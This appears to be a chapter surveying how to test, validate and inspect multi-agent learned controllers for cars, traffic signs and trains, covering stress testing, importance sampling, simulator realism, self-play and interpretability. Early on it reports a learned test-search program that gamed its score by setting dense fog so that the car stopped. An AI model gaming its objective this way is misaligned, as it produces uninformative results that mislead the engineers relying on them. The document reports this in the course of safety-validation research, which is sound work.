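In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the surroundings of the system under test and searches for ways to make it fail. The program scores higher for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. Suppose a car ahead brakes suddenly in one encounter in 1,000 and the radio link independently drops out in one in 100. Both then happen in one encounter in 100,000. A failure that needs only this combination scores higher than one that needs a rarer event, such as a lorry crossing the central barrier, so engineers learn about the more plausible danger first.

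Without the second part of the score, the search tends to find failures that are easy to cause but not very informative. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, let a learning program choose the conditions of a drive. The program learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made the car stop mid-drive.

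The rarity of dangerous events also makes it hard to train a network to find them. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to cause crashes by controlling the eight cars nearest to an automated car. Each could change lane or choose one of 31 accelerations every tenth of a second. Standard reinforcement learning made no progress because almost none of the training data contained anything dangerous. The network learned after the researchers discarded every time step at which no crash was near, which was 99.3% of them. In one of its attacks, three cars surrounded the automated car so that it could not escape.

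That attack illustrates a common objection to adversarial testing. Three human drivers are unlikely to trap a car on purpose, and perhaps no policy could have escaped. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) addresses this by penalising traffic that departs too far from normal driving. It also notes that many older searches scale poorly when several vehicles can each follow any path. Milder methods have smaller effects. For example, adversarial traffic on the test platform described in *VP-AutoTest* (2025) raised the share of hazardous events, those within 2.5 seconds of a collision, from 2.64% to 5.80%.

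A failure search is good at finding faults that engineers can fix, but it does not measure how often failures would occur in service. A search that finds nothing may just have been weak.

### Estimating how often failures occur

The simplest estimate comes from running ordinary simulated traffic and counting failures. If a failure has probability p per run, the relative standard error after n runs is about

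1 / √(n × p)

For an error of 10%, n × p must be 100, so the engineers need about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous behaviour more common and then correcting for it. Suppose a simulated driver brakes hard in one encounter in 1,000. The engineers raise this to one in ten and count each crash that follows as a hundredth of a crash. This correction is called the weight:

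weight = probability in normal traffic / probability in the altered traffic

If the altered traffic raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, and every failure has the same weight of 1/10,000, the engineers still need about 100 failures but can get them in about 10,000 runs.

The engineers do not need to know how the cars' learned policy chooses actions. The policy is the same in normal and altered traffic, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight, whether one car is under test or fifty.

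The weights are rarely equal, which increases the number of runs needed. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision by every simulated driver. Suppose each altered decision independently multiplies a failure's weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight stays the same, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per decision, and the number of runs needed grows by the same factor. With ten altered drivers, the gain disappears once each has made a few altered decisions.

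| Altered decisions per driver | Factor | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 87 | 870,000 |
| 4 | 7,500 | 75 million |
| 5 | 70,000 | 700 million |

With five decisions each, importance sampling is worse than ordinary simulation, which needs 100 million runs. A typical failure now has less than a thousandth of the average weight, and most of the true failure probability comes from a few failures with very large weights. Until one of those is sampled, the estimated failure probability is far too low.

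Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, state the problem in general form. For a failure probability P, the variance of the estimate per run is at least

P² × (e^D − 1)

where D measures how far the altered traffic is from the ideal altered traffic. D adds up over all altered vehicles and time steps, so the variance grows exponentially with both.

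Their solution is to change the traffic very little. At each step, a program rates every nearby car by multiplying the probability that its driver will make a manoeuvre by the probability that the manoeuvre will cause a crash. If there is a danger, the program changes the behaviour of the highest-rated car. In their highway tests, this affected fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the automated car. The ratings rely on a rough model of the car under test. A poor model slows the method but does not bias the result, because every manoeuvre that is possible in normal traffic stays possible.

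### The 2023 study and its successors

Feng and colleagues extended this in the 2023 study by training a neural network to decide how strongly to alter the chosen car's behaviour. In the basic test, an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Altering the traffic raised the crash rate per run from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic |
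|---|---|---|
| 400 metres, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

These are the numbers of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. On the test tracks, a Lincoln running Autoware drove with no other real cars around it, while the computer fed virtual cars into its software.

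In the first row, a crash rate of 3.21 × 10⁻³ would have required only about 9,000 runs if the weights had been equal. Unequal weights raised that number tenfold, even though the program altered one car at a time. Still, a 2,000-fold saving can make an otherwise impractical test practical.

It is less clear how well this works for controllers that coordinate. In the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues justified altering one car at a time because 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes with one or two vehicles. But those vehicles had human drivers, who did not share software. A deadlock, a growing wave of braking or a fleet-wide standstill involves many agents, and one badly behaved car may seldom cause it. The estimate would remain correct on average, but much of the reduction in testing could be lost. Feng and colleagues call it straightforward to extend the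 method to several altered cars. This may be easy to program, but each added car contributes more ratios to the weight.

The same research group later built the open-source simulator described in *TeraSim* (2025) and used it for the 2026 tests of Autoware. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Ordinary simulation would have estimated a rate that high with a 10% error after about 33,000 miles, but it would need 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The study therefore does not test the method on cars with low crash rates, where engineers need it most.

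The faults it found are more valuable. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another car entered at a particular position relative to it, and the developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light to yield to a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. The roundabout fault casts doubt on the assumption, made by the scenario tests described earlier, that a pass covers similar cases, because a slight change in position decided whether the car got stuck.

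### Where simulators differ from roads

All of these estimates describe how a system behaves in the simulator. The difference between that and its behavior in the field is called the simulation gap, and it has several sources.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other cars, even in the real vehicle on the test track |
| Delay | A simulated car may react at once, while a real one has to process images and wait for its engine or brakes |
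| Vehicle dynamics | In the highway simulations of Feng and colleagues, every lane change takes one second |
| Human reactions | The drivers in those simulations all choose their manoeuvres independently and at the same moment |
| Site | The Nashville speed-limit policy learned on seven simulated miles with one merge, then went into service on 17 miles of motorway |
| Traffic changed by the controllers | Driving data from human traffic cannot show how people behave once many cars are automated |

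Small simplifications in a simulator can reverse a result. In the string stability example, cars that kept a two-second gap damped out waves of braking, but that calculation assumed they responded immediately. If sensing, computing and the engine together delay each response by half a second, the waves still shrink. With a one-second delay, an oscillation with a period of about six seconds grows by about 60% from each car to the next, and a simulator without delay would miss this danger.

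Human reactions are harder to measure than delays. The designers of the Nashville signs assumed in training that 5% of drivers would comply with them, as *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* explains. They later measured the mismatch between simulation and road. For the merge, engineers would need to know whether people push in front of a car they recognise as automated.

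The last source in the table is specific to controllers that operate in closed loop. If automated cars leave longer gaps than people do, human drivers may cut in more often, and the cut-in frequency recorded before the automated cars arrived would then be too low. Replaying recorded traffic doesn't solve this, because a recorded car follows its old path whatever the car under test does. If the car under test brakes to let someone in, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it.

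### Measuring realism

Researchers usually measure realism by comparing distributions, for example of speeds or gaps, in simulated and recorded traffic. One common measure is the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢ × qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of recorded observations in category i, and qᵢ is the simulated share.

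A simulator can score well and still get rare conflicts wrong. If real drivers brake very hard in one observation in 10,000 and simulated drivers never do, the distance is only 0.007. A second simulator that gets hard braking right but puts 52% of cars in the left lane instead of 50% has a distance of 0.014. It scores worse, although the first simulator can never produce a crash caused by hard braking.

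Feng and colleagues compared speeds and gaps over about 20,000 simulated kilometres in the 2021 study. They cite a rate of one accident per about 770,000 kilometres for human drivers on US highways, so even a perfect simulator would probably have produced no accidents in 20,000. The comparison therefore could not show whether simulated accidents were realistic.

The best-known public contest, the Open Sim Agents Challenge, has a similar limitation. The robotaxi company Waymo launched it in 2023. Each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible eight-second continuations. The score depends on how probable the real continuation is, given the simulated ones, on features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and position on the road. This rewards variety and penalizes simulated vehicles that leave the road. But 32 short continuations cannot show whether an event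 with a probability of one in a million occurs at the right rate.

Some researchers therefore directly compare simulated rare events, such as crashes, with real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ simulated crashes per kilometre at one roundabout, against 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality, with similar crash types and severities. Liu and colleagues report 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile in their simulated town, against 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan.

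The second match is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues create crashes by making simulated drivers temporarily overlook a nearby vehicle, then adjust the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crashes resembles the records. If they checked the simulation against the same records, the agreement mainly shows that the fitting worked. The simulated town is also a copy of a test facility, so it has no public crash record of its own.

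In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), simulated road users learn risky behaviour from crash data and can shift gradually from safe to risky driving. This may make the seconds before a crash more realistic, but the data still describe how people crash with other people.

### Cars that learn from copies of themselves

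Self-play trains a policy without human data by placing it in traffic made up of copies of itself, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The largest demonstration is GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training method that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple presented in 2025. After driving about 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, their policy outperformed earlier methods on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, without having trained on any of them or on human driving. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes recorded on real roads.

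This is strong evidence that self-play can teach general driving skills, since a policy that had only learned the quirks of its own simulator would have done badly elsewhere. The training covered a wide range of conditions, although *TerraZero* (2026) points out that all the maps were synthetic and all vehicles had the same dynamics.

The most quoted figure is more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for US drivers and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The simulated figure is stricter than the police figure in one respect, because it includes every collision and departure from the road. But the policy achieved it in traffic made up of copies of itself.

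Copies of a policy trained through self-play can settle on habits that other drivers don't share. If the policy learns that the car on the ramp always goes first, two copies can merge smoothly millions of times, but the policy will come into conflict with a human driver on the motorway who doesn't give way. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this drift away from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on roads, and counters it by rewarding behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. Engineers can look for such habits by mixing policies from separate training runs, which have not adapted to each other. The benchmarks with recorded traffic are a partial check, but their scenes last only seconds and some of the recorded cars do not react.

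Independent attempts to repeat the result have so far been less successful. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it using other software, with the aim of eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match GIGAFLOW's performance, but the attempt changed parts of the training, so it does not refute the original result.

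Most of this work also gives the policy exact positions instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this source of the simulation gap by extending self-play to images, and reports that the learned behaviour carries over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the vision system. None of these results measures how often a self-play car would crash on a public road.

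### Trains on a grid

Research on learned train dispatching relies heavily on Flatland, which is much simpler than the driving simulators. In the basic set-up of Zhang and colleagues' study with Deutsche Bahn, the map has 30 by 30 cells and two or three towns, with at most two tracks between towns. Ten, 20 or 30 trains move one cell per step and never break down.

Trains on Flatland's grid have no realistic braking distance. A real train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so a dispatcher has to decide much earlier which train will wait. Flatland also leaves out most of the signalling. These omissions make it unsuitable for predicting delays on an actual line, but it is useful for comparing algorithms because it preserves the problem of ordering trains so that they do not block each other.

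In one study, standard training with a central critic broke down with more than ten trains. The study's alternative is a critic that relates only trains close together on the track. With 30 trains that each have three neighbours, it would handle 90 pairs instead of the roughly 900 needed to relate every train to every other. This method did better than other MARL methods and performed well under changed conditions.

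Zhang and colleagues argue that operations research methods, which were still ahead on Flatland in 2024, depend on expert knowledge and adapt poorly to surprises, whereas a learned policy can react to them. That may be true, but a set-up without breakdowns removes the surprises that would favour learning.

Later work has not settled the comparison. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) still uses Flatland, so its results rely on the same simplified grid. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports a speed advantage for the German planner in a more detailed simulator, but only in computing time. A convincing comparison would give both kinds of method the same breakdowns and the same time to respond, and then measure the delay to passengers and freight.

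### Showing that a simulator is credible

A simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every respect, and none is. Engineers have to show that it is credible separately for each stated claim. Flatland may be good enough to show that a dispatching policy causes deadlocks, but no amount of checking would make it suitable for a claim about braking. For the merge, engineers could show credibility as follows.

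1. **State the claim with its conditions and a number.** For example: on this ramp, in dry daylight, two learned cars collide in fewer than one in a million merges.

2. **Find out what the claim depends on.** The engineers change one part of the simulator at a time, such as the delay, the grip of the tyres or the frequency of cut-ins, and see which changes affect the collision rate. The appearance of the trees will not matter if the policy receives positions from radar.

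3. **Compare the important parts with field data that nobody used to build the simulator.** If recordings from the spring set the drivers' behaviour, recordings from the autumn can test it. The comparison has to include the rare behaviour that leads to collisions, such as hard braking, and not just average speeds.

4. **Predict the outcome of a physical test before running it.** A real car among virtual ones, as in the tests of Autoware, can expose errors in delay and vehicle dynamics without endangering anyone. Liu and colleagues saw similar crashes on the track and in simulation. Because they bypassed the car's perception both times, the agreement does not cover sensors.

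5. **Carry the remaining uncertainty into the result.** A standard error of 10% reflects only the chance variation between runs. Suppose the simulator gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per merge, but drivers on the real ramp brake hard three times as often as simulated ones. If collisions rise in proportion, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the claim fails, however many runs the engineers add.

6. **Repeat the checks when something relevant changes.** A new policy may exploit a part of the simulator that the old one never reached, such as a gap that real drivers would close. A larger share of learned cars also changes how the people around them drive, so a simulator that was credible for ten cars may not be credible for 1,000.

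## Inspecting what the agents have learned

What the agents will do in situations that engineers never simulated depends on the rule they have learned, which simulation does not reveal. A motorway car that yields in every simulated merge may have learned to yield to any car on the ramp, or only to cars that approach at the speeds common in the simulator. Both rules produce the same behaviour in those simulations, but they produce different behaviour when a car comes down the ramp unusually slowly.

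The choice of inspection tool depends on whether the inspector wants to know what rule one agent follows, how the group divides its work, what information the network contains, or where a failure began.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart in which each branching point compares one input with a threshold and each path ends in an action. Engineers can fit a tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree is then called a surrogate policy, a simpler model that people can read instead of the network.

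Training a decision tree on a recording of what the network does in many situations works poorly, because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never encountered. If the tree brakes slightly late at the merge, the car ends up closer to the ramp car than it ever did under the network, and the recording contains no example of what to do next.

VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, avoids this by letting the tree drive during training. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, describe a cycle of four steps:

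1. The latest tree drives in the simulator, and a program records its observations. In the first round the network drives instead.
2. The program draws a training set from all recordings so far, favouring observations in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. It labels each observation with the action the network would have chosen.
4. It fits a new tree to these labels.

After the last round, the program tests all the trees and keeps the best one. The weight of an observation o in the second step is

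weight = V(o) − lowest Q(o, a)

where V(o) is the total reward to expect if the network stays in control, and Q(o, a) is the reward to expect if the agent first takes action a. Suppose V is 10 on an empty road and the worst action lowers this to 9.5. The weight is 0.5. Beside a ramp car, the worst action causes a crash and lowers the expected reward from 10 to −190, so the weight is 200. The program is then 400 times as likely to pick that observation for training.

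VIPER handles one agent. IVIPER runs it separately for each agent, which is simple but leaves the trees uncoordinated. MAVIPER trains the trees jointly, which takes far more computation on some tasks. Chen, Milani and colleagues introduce HydraVIPER, which coordinates the trees in the second step by weighting each moment by the difference in value between the team's best and worst joint actions. All the trees then learn from the same critical moments, although HydraVIPER still fits each tree separately.

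The three versions were tested on two road corridors in the traffic simulator SUMO, one with three junctions in Cologne and the other with seven in Ingolstadt. One agent controlled the lights at each junction. Each tree could make at most four comparisons in a row, which limited it to 16 outcomes.

| Controller | Queue length, Cologne | Queue length, Ingolstadt | Time to produce the trees, Ingolstadt |
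|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 18.9 | 23.0 | – |
| IVIPER trees | 22.1 | 21.5 | 21 hours |
| MAVIPER trees | 25.9 | 24.3 | 16 hours |
| HydraVIPER trees | 16.7 | 19.8 | 3 hours |

The HydraVIPER trees clearly beat the network in Ingolstadt, but in Cologne the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. One of the Ingolstadt trees starts with a rule that a traffic engineer can check in minutes. It counts the cars waiting to turn left out of a side street, then mostly favours the main road if there are few and the turning traffic otherwise.

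Trees did worse on a task in which three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding; the HydraVIPER trees incurred an 18% higher penalty than the network. The optimal policy depends on the positions of all the other agents, which takes many comparisons to express in a tree.

The weighting step also limits group size, because the program must go through every joint action. The seven junctions in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions. Splitting the junctions into two teams cut the larger team's joint actions to as few as 72 and the computing time by up to 47%, while queues stayed similar. The 67 speed-limit controllers near Nashville would have about 10²⁰ joint actions even if each had only two options, so their teams would have to be small.

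### Why 98% agreement is not enough

A tree that produces queues 14% shorter than the network's, as in Ingolstadt, must act differently from the network in some situations, so it describes the network less accurately even though it controls traffic better. An inspector who wants to understand the network needs to know the tree's fidelity, the share of steps in which both choose the same action.

Fidelity for one agent says little about a group. Suppose each of the 67 Nashville controllers has a tree that agrees with it in 98% of steps. If the disagreements are independent, all 67 trees match in

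0.98⁶⁷ ≈ 0.26

or about 26% of steps. In the other 74%, at least one tree posts a different limit from the network. For all the trees to match in 98% of steps, each would have to agree with its controller 99.97% of the time.

The disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring signs share a policy and see similar traffic. One mismatch can also cause others, because each sign's decision depends on its downstream neighbour's. At one extreme, all 67 trees disagree in the same 2% of steps, and the group matches fully in the other 98%. At the other, the mismatches are spread out so that at least one occurs in every step. Per-agent agreement is 98% in both cases, so the inspector has to measure agreement for the group directly.

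An average fidelity figure also doesn't show where the disagreements occur. Suppose traffic flows freely in 98% of steps, and the network always posts 70 miles per hour in those steps. A tree with no branches that always posts 70 has 98% fidelity, yet it is wrong in front of every queue. Fidelity figures are much more useful if the inspector calculates them separately for each dangerous situation in the hazard analysis.

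VIPER's weights help because they are larger for moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences. But the weights come from value estimates learned in training. If the simulator never produced a certain kind of crash, the weights for the moments before it may be too small, and the tree will then fit those moments poorly.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Decision trees are far easier to verify than neural networks. For example, a small tree for a speed-limit sign can be written as a table with one row for each path.

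| Traffic speed downstream | Share of the road occupied | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mph or less | More than 20% | 40 mph |
| 35 mph or less | 20% or less | 50 mph |
| More than 35 mph | More than 10% | 60 mph |
| More than 35 mph | 10% or less | 70 mph |

Suppose the requirement is that the sign never posts more than 50 when traffic downstream is slower than 40. The first two rows meet it, but the last two do not because they also apply to speeds between 35 and 40. When the engineer raises the threshold from 35 to 40, all four rows meet the requirement. Every possible input falls into one of these rows, so the proof is complete. A tree with four levels has at most 16 rows to check, far fewer than the combinations of on and off neurons in even a small network.

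Engineers still need a model of how the traffic moves to prove that cars controlled by a decision tree never collide, as they do for a neural network. The tree only simplifies each step of the calculation.

None of this proves anything about the network, which may still post a limit of 70 in front of a queue in the steps where it disagrees with the tree, however correct the tree is. Engineers can remove the problem by deploying the tree instead of the network, as Chen, Milani and colleagues intend. They could also keep the network and install the corrected tree as a safety guard that caps the limit the network can post. Proving that the network agrees with the tree everywhere would also work, but is about as hard as verifying the network directly.

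### Policies built on named concepts

Concept policies have an intermediate stage that people can read. One part of the network turns the observation into values for concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "the ramp car will arrive first" or "a lorry is close behind". A second part chooses the action from these values alone.

If the motorway car fails to yield, the inspector can tell whether the network estimated the order of arrival incorrectly, which is a perception fault, or estimated it correctly but still made the car go, which is a decision fault. The two faults need different repairs. The inspector can also set a concept, such as the order of arrival, by hand and check that the action changes as it should.

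Poupart and colleagues regard predicting concepts as a new way to make policies readable by design, but Chen, Milani and colleagues say that defining the concepts takes extensive work. In a multi-agent system, the most useful concepts concern other agents' intentions, which are hard to label because those agents may not have chosen an action yet.

The concept names can also mislead if the values are graded numbers such as 0.63, because training can encode extra information in the decimals. The action may then depend on things that none of the names describe. An inspector can test for this by rounding every value to yes or no. If the policy then performs much worse, the names do not fully describe the information it uses.

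### Who does what, and when

An inspector can understand every agent's rule and still not know how the group will behave. Agents that act on their own observations also have no common clock, so the order of events may be unclear. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of such groups by merging each agent's list of completed tasks into one diagram.

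Suppose three engines work in a shunting yard. Engine 1 fetches wagons and engine 2 clears the track. The two engines then work together to couple a train, and engine 2 departs. Engine 3 only refuels. The diagram has arrows from fetching and clearing to coupling, and from coupling to departing. No arrow joins fetching and clearing, because either could come first, and no arrow connects refuelling to the other tasks.

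A second program compares diagrams from many simulated runs to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they do not do it under given conditions, and what they do afterwards. If a user asked when engines 1 and 2 couple the train, it would answer that the wagons must be there, the track must be clear, and engine 3 may need to have refuelled. The refuelling condition is uncertain because the diagram does not specify whether refuelling comes before coupling.

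The diagrams are compact. For nine agents with seven tasks, they had 8 nodes, compared with 534 when each agent was charted separately. In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate charts, but they rated the summaries higher only for completeness. In the second, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated those answers higher on all seven scales, including trust.

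These results are encouraging for people who have to supervise a group of agents, but the participants came from university mailing lists, not from among dispatchers or safety assessors, and were in their early twenties on average. Even with the better summary, they got nearly 30% of the answers wrong. All four test worlds were simple grids. In one, a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which may be accurate but is no use for running a warehouse.

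The summaries also describe the order of events, not their causes. If engine 1 fetches wagons before coupling in every run, the program reports that fetching them first is required, although the policy might go ahead with coupling even without any wagons. To find out, the inspector has to remove the wagons from the simulation and run it again.

In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) summarise a run as a short plan and test the plan by having the agents follow it. Their method divides the run into time intervals, keeps the actions that at least a chosen number of agents take in each, and merges repetitions. Agents following the plan won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the original policy. The abstract claims only that the plans achieve 93% of the original performance. Either way, this test is better evidence than a survey, although 31 people also judged the plans clear and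 useful.

A plan can work well and still omit what a safety inspector is looking for. For example, if the method keeps only actions that two or more agents take, the summary will leave out a single car's failure to brake.

### Dividing the credit among agents

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a group's result among its members. Each agent's share is how much adding it improves the result, averaged over every order in which the agents could be added one by one.

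Suppose three speed-limit signs, A, B and C, together save 12 hours of delay a day. A sign that is not in the group just posts a fixed limit. Simulations give the following savings for the smaller groups:

- A alone saves nothing, B alone saves 2 hours, and C alone saves 4
- A and B save 8 hours, A and C save 4, and B and C save 6

| Order in which the signs join | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
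| A, B, C | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **5** | **4** |

Sign A is useless alone but gets credit for 3 hours because it makes B more effective. An engineer who tested the signs one at a time might have removed A. C adds 4 hours regardless of which other signs are present.

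Three signs have eight possible groups, including the empty one. Ten signs have 1,024 and 67 signs have about 1.5 × 10²⁰, and each group needs its own simulations. Engineers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but even 1,000 orders of 67 signs take about 67,000 evaluations. Because of the computation involved, Poupart and colleagues suggest trying relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the inputs that contributed to it.

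Shapley values suit questions about efficiency better than those about safety. If two cars both go at a merge and crash, each receives half the blame, even if one had a clear duty to yield, because neither would have crashed alone. An agent can also have a high average Shapley value and still cause a rare crash.

### Looking inside the network

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should study these activations directly in multi-agent policies, using methods developed mostly for image and language networks.

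**Probes** show what information the activations contain. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the motorway car's network represents the ramp car's next move. The inspector records the activations in thousands of merges, fits a weighted sum of them that predicts whether the ramp car goes, and tests it on new merges. An accurate prediction shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The ramp car's speed is part of the observation, so the prediction may rely on that. For comparison, the inspector can fit a second probe to the raw observation alone. Researchers have used probes to track what AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned during training.

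**Activation patching** tests whether the network uses the information. In one merge the ramp car hangs back, and the motorway car brakes at 0.5 m/s². In another the ramp car pushes forward, and the motorway car brakes at 3 m/s². The inspector replays the first merge but copies a few activations from the second into the network. If the car now brakes at 2.5 m/s², the patch accounts for

(2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 80%

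of the difference. Those activations therefore carry most of the information that made the car brake harder.

Both methods require the inspector to guess in advance which quantities a network represents. **Sparse autoencoders** search for these quantities without such a guess. They are needed because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes several of them.

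For example, two neurons might represent three things as directions:

- a red light as (1, 0)
- a queue ahead as (0, 1)
- a left turn as (−0.7, −0.7)

The first neuron responds to both the red light and the left turn, so its value alone is ambiguous. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns the directions from many recorded activations. It describes each activation vector x as

x ≈ D × z

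where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each is present. Training keeps the error small while forcing most entries of z to be zero. The vector (0.3, −0.7) then has a simple reading, a red light together with a left turn. The method relies on only a few things being present at once. If all three are, the vector is (0.3, 0.3), which looks like a faint red light and a faint queue.

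In 2026, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) was an early example. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that receives one camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. It found four groups of features whose members tend to be active together. One group was associated with left turns, one with right turns, and two with driving straight, one slowly and the other fast. The intended route could be identified from these groups with 98.3% accuracy.

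That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the route is one of the planner's inputs. The result mainly confirms that the method can recover information that was certain to be there. Two other tests are more informative. In the first, the researchers edited images, for instance to change a traffic light, while keeping all other inputs the same, and specific features responded. In the second, they artificially strengthened single features, and the planned path changed steadily in its braking, curvature or sideways position. This is evidence that the features affect the plan rather than merely correlate with it.

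The camera image, including its interactions with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features. The rest came from the route and the car's own recent motion. Gagvani and colleagues mention earlier research in which a car's past motion alone was enough to score well on benchmarks with recorded drives. This would worry a safety inspector, because a planner that relies heavily on past motion might do well on those benchmarks and still react too little to a car that suddenly cuts in. The share of variation does not prove this, since a rarely active feature can still trigger emergency braking, but the inspector can use it to decide what to test next.

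The planner drives one car, so the study does not examine coordination. In a multi-agent policy, the interesting features would represent what other agents are about to do, but the policy may not encode this information in distinct features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that the internal representations of robot policies need not consist of clean concepts.

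Because the agents in Nashville share a policy, an inspector has one network to examine instead of 67. The inspector has to start again after retraining, however, because different activations may then represent the same quantity.

### Tracing a failure to its first agent

The first agent that visibly fails is often not the one that caused the problem. In the string stability example, a small variation in speed more than triples over 20 cars. An alarm triggered by harsh braking would go off at the back of the line, although the cause is at the front.

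Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, call the true source Patient-0 and look for it in two stages. The first stage finds agents whose policy has become fragile, meaning that a tiny change in the observation could greatly alter their behaviour. For each agent, the program calculates

J = −log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of the agent's preferred action. It shifts the observation slightly and compares the new value of J with the value that a straight-line prediction gives. The difference is small where the policy responds smoothly and large where it bends sharply.

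Suppose the motorway car's probability of slowing down is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), where x is how many metres the ramp car is past a threshold. Three metres past it, the car is almost certain to slow down, and a shift of half a metre gives a difference of about 0.001. At the threshold, the same shift gives 0.12, over a hundred times as much. Agents are sometimes near a threshold in normal operation, so the program first estimates each agent's usual range from fault-free runs. It then flags any agent that goes well beyond this range and treats the first one flagged as the suspect.

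The second stage checks whether somebody else pushed the suspect into this state. It uses the critic, the network that estimates during training how good a joint action is. If an action is a single number, the program calculates

D = g² × H

where g is how strongly agent j's action affects agent i's expected cost, and H is the curvature of that effect. A positive D means that deviations by j have a growing effect on i, and a negative D means that the effect levels off. The program moves from the suspect to the agent with the strongest growing influence on it, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source. The result is a map of how the failure spread.

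Shefin, Gupta and colleagues tested the method in 500 runs of a simple navigation task with three or five agents and 100 runs of the computer game StarCraft II. They caused the failures by attacking an agent, so they knew which agent the method should identify. It identified the correct agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the test. In the navigation task, guessing would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth of the time with five, so this is a strong result for small groups.

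The method may not work for transport fleets, because it assumes that each failure starts with one agent. If fog or a faulty update makes 50 cars with a shared policy fail together, the method would still return one car as the source, and investigators might repair only that car when the fault is in all of them. Before using the method, they should check whether several agents became fragile at about the same time.

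Inspection also depends on data that engineers may not keep. They normally discard the critic after training, and they may not record every agent's observations and actions on a common clock. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues can fit a substitute critic afterwards, but only from recorded runs, so a fleet on public roads has to be recording before an accident happens.

### Reasons for a single decision

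A dispatcher whose request the shield has just refused wants to know why. Most shields are large tables of permitted actions, which nobody can read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generate the reason in three levels of detail. The first is a decision tree that classifies the situation:

- safe, if every action carries an acceptably low risk
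- critical, if only some actions do
- dangerous, if none does but no harm has occurred yet
- unsafe, if the requirement is already broken

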